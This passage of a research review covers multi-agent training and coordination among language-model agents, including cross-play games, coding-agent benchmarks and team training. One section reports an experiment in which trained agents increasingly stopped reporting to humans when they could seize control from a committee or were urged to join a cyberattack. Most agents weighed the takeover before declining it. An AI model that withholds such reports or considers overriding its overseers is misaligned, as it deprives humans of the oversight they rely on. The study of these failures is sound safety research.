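Where the team beat the single agent, letting one agent think longer recovered about four fifths of the pooled gain, and nearly all of the gain on the olympiad proofs. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more computation. A bigger team wasn't always better, since teams with four hires scored 45.2% on the proofs.

The team's clearer advantage was speed. Assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second, Zarov and colleagues calculated that the team needed 48 minutes per proof problem and the single agent with the same number of tokens needed 132. On average, the team was about three times as fast as the long-thinking agent and nearly twice as fast as the eight separate agents.

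Two models without this training did worse as teams than as single agents, even though the teams had a message board and a CEO. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model, and Inkling Small, a larger model, each scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks as an eight-hire team than as a single agent with the same tools. The average losses were 2.7 and 5.2 points. Zarov and colleagues caution that the models may have struggled with unfamiliar software rather than with coordination.

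The organisations also changed during training. In software projects, the share of hires with titles such as "Lead Engineer" rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads wrote much of the code themselves, and the other specialists read the leads' records 15 times as often as those of ordinary colleagues. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. So a single advantage was enough for roles to develop, although the software had already put a CEO at the top.

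Zarov and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement required a shared reward, because they didn't have the computing power to train a single agent for comparison in the same environments with the same amount of computation. They also needed large batches to average out the noise, and they don't know if the method would work with hundreds of agents.

### Refusing harm but no longer reporting it

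Zarov and colleagues tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200, in three scenarios where the right response might include telling a human. They ran each scenario 30 times with every version.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | No agent did so | In every run at step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 |
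| Other agents urge them to join a cyberattack | No agent joined | In 77% of runs at step 50, 20% at step 100 and at most 3% from step 150 |
| Engineers must sign a falsified safety report | At least 99% refused at every step | By 68% of engineers at step 50, about 37% at steps 165 to 170 and 53% at step 200 |

Reporting fell persistently in the first two scenarios. In the third, it recovered to 68% by step 190, and the change between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the takeover scenario, for example, about 90% considered using their power to override the committee, and all decided against it.

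Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They hypothesise that training never rewarded the agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, so the agents came to focus on their own group. They say their experiments don't isolate this cause. Without a comparison to a single agent trained in the same environments, it is also unclear whether the shared reward contributed at all. Other researchers have found that single agents report wrongdoing less often when tasks are more complex or offer alternatives to reporting. Testing the hypothesis would require another training run that rewards external reports, which Zarov and colleagues plan to try.

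Training agents on one organisation's collective reward didn't make them generally more cooperative in games with individual payoffs. In an eight-player Stag Hunt, where hunting the stag pays off only if at least six players do it, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% as the agents increasingly reasoned that they couldn't count on the others. In a public goods game, contributions stayed at 94–97% when players could punish each other, but without punishment they fell from 81% at step 100 to 31% at step 150 and only partly recovered.

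### Who can train a team this way

Training all the agents requires write access to every model's weights. MAGRPO updates each model separately, and Avalon-M1's training updates the one set of weights that all its agents share. A central critic doesn't remove this requirement, because its estimates are useful only if the trainer can use them to update the models.

A customer who combines closed models from several vendors has no such access. The customer can send prompts, read the responses and score the results, but can't compute the gradient ∇ log πᵢ or change the weights. The customer can still choose the models, rewrite their prompts and change how they exchange messages. The customer could also train their own orchestrator and use the vendors' models as frozen workers, as Moonshot did with its own models. This requires write access only to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator may have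 to adapt again whenever a vendor updates a worker.

Vendors could in principle train their models together without sharing weights, because MAGRPO's update splits into one part per model, as the policy gradient does in Peshkin and colleagues' proof. They would still have to agree on the tasks, the reward, the group size and the timing of updates.

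## Can language-model agents from different developers coordinate without joint training?

Some software already combines agents that run on models from several developers, and Hayler and colleagues give the coding tool Cursor as an example. Its agents were not trained together, so they must coordinate zero-shot, like the robots from companies A and B. Two Oxford-led studies from November 2026, which share two authors, have results that seem to conflict on whether language models can do this. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models coordinate badly even in games with only a few moves. Chirra and colleagues found that newer models can write programs that cooperate with unfamiliar partners far better than trained networks do, on two benchmarks where such networks had struggled.

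### Each model has its own "natural" code

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on nine small games. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the game so far, then names its next action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play every role. Neither kind practises. The researchers explained cross-play in the prompts and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score.

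In Cat and Dog, Alice can guarantee the team 5 points by removing the wall, or gamble on a light signal that has no agreed meaning. Four models played it as text agents in both roles, with five games per pairing. The 12 pairings of different models averaged 2.9 points. As Alice, Gemini 3.1 Pro always removed the wall, so it earned 5 points with every partner. With DeepSeek V3.2 as Alice, the average was −1 when Bob was Grok 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

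The models' written reasoning shows how such failures arise. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. It then chose "on" for cat, arguing that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code the natural convention and guessed dog, which lost 10 points. Its reasoning never mentioned declining to guess, which would have earned 0.5 points.

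If each model had a stable idea of what is natural, two copies of it could safely use the light. Gemini 3 Pro managed this. Hayler and colleagues then told several models that their partner was an identical copy, and most did worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue" or translating the rules into German also changed what several models did, although the payoffs stayed the same.

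More capable models were not reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always made the right choices in both roles, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did badly. Raising reasoning effort from low to high lowered GPT-5 mini's average score with a copy of itself from 3.2 to 0.9, but it helped Claude Opus 5, which as Alice went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall at most 11% of the time at any effort level, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

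### Alphabetical order as a convention

The code agents often based their signals on alphabetical order. Many programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so that "on" meant cat, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Other programs treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which makes "off" mean cat. The alphabetical rule also depends on the language, because in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

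The table shows average scores for programs written by five models. For the last column, the prompts also included a shared written definition of good coordination.

| Game | Self-play | Separate runs of one model | Different models | Different models, with definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions (ten rounds) | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
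| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | −16.0 |

In Narrow Tunnel, two agents must swap ends of a passage that is too narrow for both at one spot, and they lose a point for every turn they take. One agent has to go first, as in the warehouse corridor. Hayler and colleagues based the game on a video of two Waymo cars that each kept trying to let the other pass.

Tiny Hanabi Fixed is the exception in the table. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and can either signal it with action A or C or take a safe action worth 8 points. The two ways of matching signals to cards each earn 10 points if both players use the same one. Nearly all the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, a choice that is hard to justify from the payoffs but follows the order of the letters and numbers. A method that ignores names couldn't choose between the two matchings, so it would have to take the safe 8 points.

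The same habit of following alphabetical order lowers scores when the payoffs favour a different code. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse matching guarantees 10 points. Some programs found it and others followed the alphabet, so pairs of different models averaged 6.5 points. In another game, agents had to pick the same lever. One lever was worth slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff.

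### Agreeing on principles instead of signals

Under Other-Play, designers agree on a learning rule but not on a particular policy. Hayler and colleagues propose an equivalent for language models called the coordination-friendly definition, a short text that every developer adds to its agents' prompts. Their hand-written version tells an agent to reject any plan that relies on a signal that an equivalent signal could replace, or on roles that the players could swap.

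Text agents with this text in their prompts earned exactly 5 points in every Cat and Dog pairing, including those that had averaged −1. Examples of good play from three other games raised the average across different models to 4.8, but individual pairings still ranged from −1 to 7.

The definition can also make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players repeat a version of Cat and Dog ten times, so they can work out a code in the early rounds and use it later. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the definition and exactly 50 with it, because with it they chose the safe but lower-scoring option in every round. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. The definition discouraged either player from arbitrarily taking the role of going first, so both waited for the other, and Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to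 30%.

The benefits were smaller for code agents, whose gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed clearly in only two games. Hayler and colleagues also had a language model evolve a definition. The resulting single sentence favours actions that make sense under several interpretations and rejects those that work only if the partner "infers one specific unstated rationale". It improved Grok's results more than the hand-written text did, and brought modest gains when programs written by different models played together.

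### Programs that improve through practice games

Chirra and colleagues gave models more time and better tools. Their coding agents combine a language model with a standard programming tool, such as Codex or Claude Code, and work as follows:

1. The agent receives the rules, a description of what each player can see, and a simulator that it can run but whose code it can't read. It has no internet access.
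2. It writes a program for each role. A program may store its own past observations but can't read its partner's memory.
3. For up to two hours, it lets its programs play each other, studies the results and rewrites them.
4. It keeps the version that it expects to do best with independently written partners. During the scored games, the program runs without the language model.

Each model did this six times, from a fresh start and with a differently worded prompt. The agents could not test their programs against those from other runs, so they had to judge compatibility for themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to practise with, much as a designer does in fictitious co-play.

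The main test was OvercookedV2, in which two cooks must prepare a recipe that only one of them can see. The table shows cross-play scores between separate runs. GPT-5.6 Luna is a weaker model.

| Layout | Best of six trained baselines | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 112 | 85 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 62 | 110 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 46 | 82 | 137 | 134 |
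| Grounded Coordination Ring | 83 | 105 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 7 | 8 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Wide | 23 | 4 | 177 | 218 |

Ordinary self-play agents scored 36 in Demo Cook Simple. The scores of the strongest models' programs dropped only slightly when they switched partners. Astra's programs scored 198 with their own partners and 191 with programs from other runs.

The programs solved different layouts in different ways. In Demo Cook, the cook who can see the recipe puts the first ingredient in the pot, and the other fetches more of that ingredient. In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook gives up some reward to press the button that displays the recipe.

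The Test-Time layouts have no such button, so the cooks must agree on signals while they play. In one of Astra's programs, the informed cook places a marker on a counter and watches which ingredient the other adds. It reuses markers that led to the right ingredient and tries another if nothing happens. The other cook also learns from the markers, concluding that it is making the wrong dish if the marker changes while food is already in the pot. The code is fixed before play but lets both partners change their behaviour during a game, which Other-Play and off-belief learning don't encourage.

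The results carried over to the card game Yokai. With nine cards and perfect memory, Astra's programs scored 7.3 across runs and Fable's 7.0, compared with 4.8 for Other-Play. In a version without perfect memory, they scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games.

Chirra and colleagues also paired programs by models from different developers. These mixed pairs scored above the best cross-play result of the trained baselines in every OvercookedV2 and Yokai setting tested. Astra and Fable did best together. Some mixed pairs still scored lower than each program did with its own partner.

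### Following human conventions in Hanabi

The coding agents were weaker in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues suspect that a hand-written program has trouble tracking what a long series of hints implies, whereas a recurrent network can learn to do this from billions of practice steps.

Human players often agree on conventions before a game, and one group publishes its conventions online. Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents the group's beginner-level conventions. They then tested the programs with two kinds of outside partner: bots trained on records of human games, and a bot that the player community built to follow the published conventions. The table shows average scores out of 25.

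| Method | Self-play | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Bot following published rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO with high randomness bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, no conventions given | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, conventions given | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
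| Network guided by Astra's programs | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Independent PPO's first two scores look close to perfect, but its average fell to 4.4 with the bot that follows published rules. A small gap between separate runs is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will do with partners from elsewhere. The programs scored about 5 points lower across runs but did much better with that bot, even before they received its rules.

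The last row combines both approaches. A recurrent network trains by self-play with independent PPO, while an extra term pulls it towards the program's choices:

loss = self-play loss − λ · E[ log π(a* | hᵢ) ], with λ = 0.2

Here a* is the action the program would take after history hᵢ. If the network gives that action a probability of 0.5, the extra term adds 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ 0.14 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it adds 0.02. The network can still depart from the program where doing so brings a large enough benefit in self-play. The program in effect sets the convention, and self-play improves how well the network plays by it. Paired with the rule-following bot, the guided network scored slightly higher than the 21.1 that two copies of the bot score together.

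### How far the two studies conflict

Chirra and colleagues used newer models than most of those in Hayler and colleagues' study, and let them revise their programs. To separate the two effects, they also asked models to write a program in a single answer. Both the model and revision matter. In Demo Cook Simple, revision raised the cross-play score from 56 to 85 for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 88 to 174 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 151 to 191 for GPT-6 Astra. Even without revision, Astra's programs beat the strongest trained baseline in nine of ten settings, with Hanabi the exception.

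Newer models alone don't explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it gambled on the light about nine times in ten. But in Grounded Coordination Simple, a longer version of the same problem, its single-answer programs scored 130 both in self-play and across runs. The equal scores suggest that these programs used no private signals.

The payoffs could be part of the reason. In Cat and Dog, the light beats the safe plan if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her code. In OvercookedV2, a correct dish earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20 and pressing the button loses 5. If each dish needs its own button press, the safe plan earns 15 points per dish, and a signal with no penalty is better only if the cooks are more than 87.5% sure that they read it the same way. Writing a whole program may also encourage a model to consider both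 roles, although Hayler and colleagues generally found that code agents relied on arbitrary conventions more than text agents did.

Chirra and colleagues did not test their agents on Cat and Dog, so it is unclear whether the strongest models would now remove the wall. Their results do show that poor coordination is not a general limit of language models. Hayler and colleagues' results still give reason to doubt that weaker models, or models that choose actions one at a time from a prompt, can coordinate well. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs still failed almost completely in the Test-Time layouts.

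More capable models aren't necessarily more compatible. When Chirra and colleagues told the coding agents to maximise self-play scores instead, stronger models scored higher with their own partners, but the gap between their self-play and cross-play scores also grew. A strong model can write either kind of program, so compatibility depends heavily on what its developer asks for.

### What counts as separate training

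Two networks trained separately from random weights share only the task and the algorithm, whereas two coding runs of the same language model share all its weights. Even models from different developers were trained on much of the same text, which may include published strategies for the games in these tests. Chirra and colleagues accept that this shared knowledge may help the programs coordinate, but point out that people cooperating with strangers also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

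To find out whether the models had memorised solutions, Chirra and colleagues asked them about OvercookedV2. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts or describe their coordination problems, while Claude Fable 5.1 named all six. No model could reproduce a layout exactly. On two new layouts the researchers designed, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 across runs. Independent PPO scored 31 and 36, although it roughly matched or beat Astra's programs in self-play. Memorised solutions therefore can't explain most of the success, but these tests don't measure how much the models gain from a shared sense of what is obvious.

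The runs also shared an aim, since every prompt said that the partner would be an independently written program and warned against private conventions. This is close to the stricter requirement that Treutlein and colleagues suggested, under which designers may agree only on a general idea. Companies A and B could adopt such an instruction without revealing anything about their models. But if A asked for compatibility while B asked for the highest self-play score, B's program might use signals that A's couldn't read. These experiments don't include such a pair.

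### Longer tasks and shared code

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, trade, build and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act at the same moment. In others, one agent starts the job and a teammate must finish it within a time limit. The agents can message each other, and which jobs need teamwork changes from game to game.

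Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models as text agents in teams of three copies of the same model. In the hardest setting, the teams averaged 6.2% of the maximum reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the reward available for coordinated tasks, about as much as networks trained in the game for a billion steps (17.6%). GPT-5.4 earned only 4.2%, although it ranked second on ordinary tasks. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell to 5.3%, while its score on ordinary tasks changed little.

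Tessera and colleagues also formed six teams of three different models and compared each team's scores with the average its models achieved in teams of their own copies. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most did slightly better at ordinary tasks. Coordination also varied with which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% for coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% when the models rotated roles and Gemini became the miner. The average for teams of copies was 11.9%. The researchers treat these results as initial evidence because they cover only six teams. The study included no Claude models and none as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

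*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in software development, using 652 tasks in which two agents add different features to the same code. The features are compatible, but the agents usually have to edit overlapping parts. Each agent works on its own copy of the code and sees only its own assignment, though the two can exchange messages at any time. The evaluation program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

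When two agents each built one feature in separate workspaces, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. Both agents in each pair were copies of the same model, so differences between developers can't explain the failures. Part of the gap probably comes from the separate workspaces, because a single agent can test both features together as it works.

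In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Some decline is unsurprising if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 47% for four. The further drop to 30.0% suggests that coordination became harder.

The agents spent as much as 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would change which lines and still make incompatible assumptions about what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance because a question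 went unanswered.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both date from 2025, so their success rate is a poor guide to what current models can do. Chirra and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, in which about 10,000 agents collaborated on a solution. That work shows how much teamwork among agents has improved, but a single developer ran all of them.

In all of these tests, the agents succeed or fail together. CooperBench comes closest to giving them separate interests, since each agent receives its own feature, but the pair passes only if both features work. ALEM gives agents individual rewards by default, yet Tessera and colleagues score the team. No agent could therefore improve its result by misleading its partner. By contrast, if two companies' coding agents earned money only for their own features, each company might prefer a merge that keeps its own changes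 and breaks the other's.
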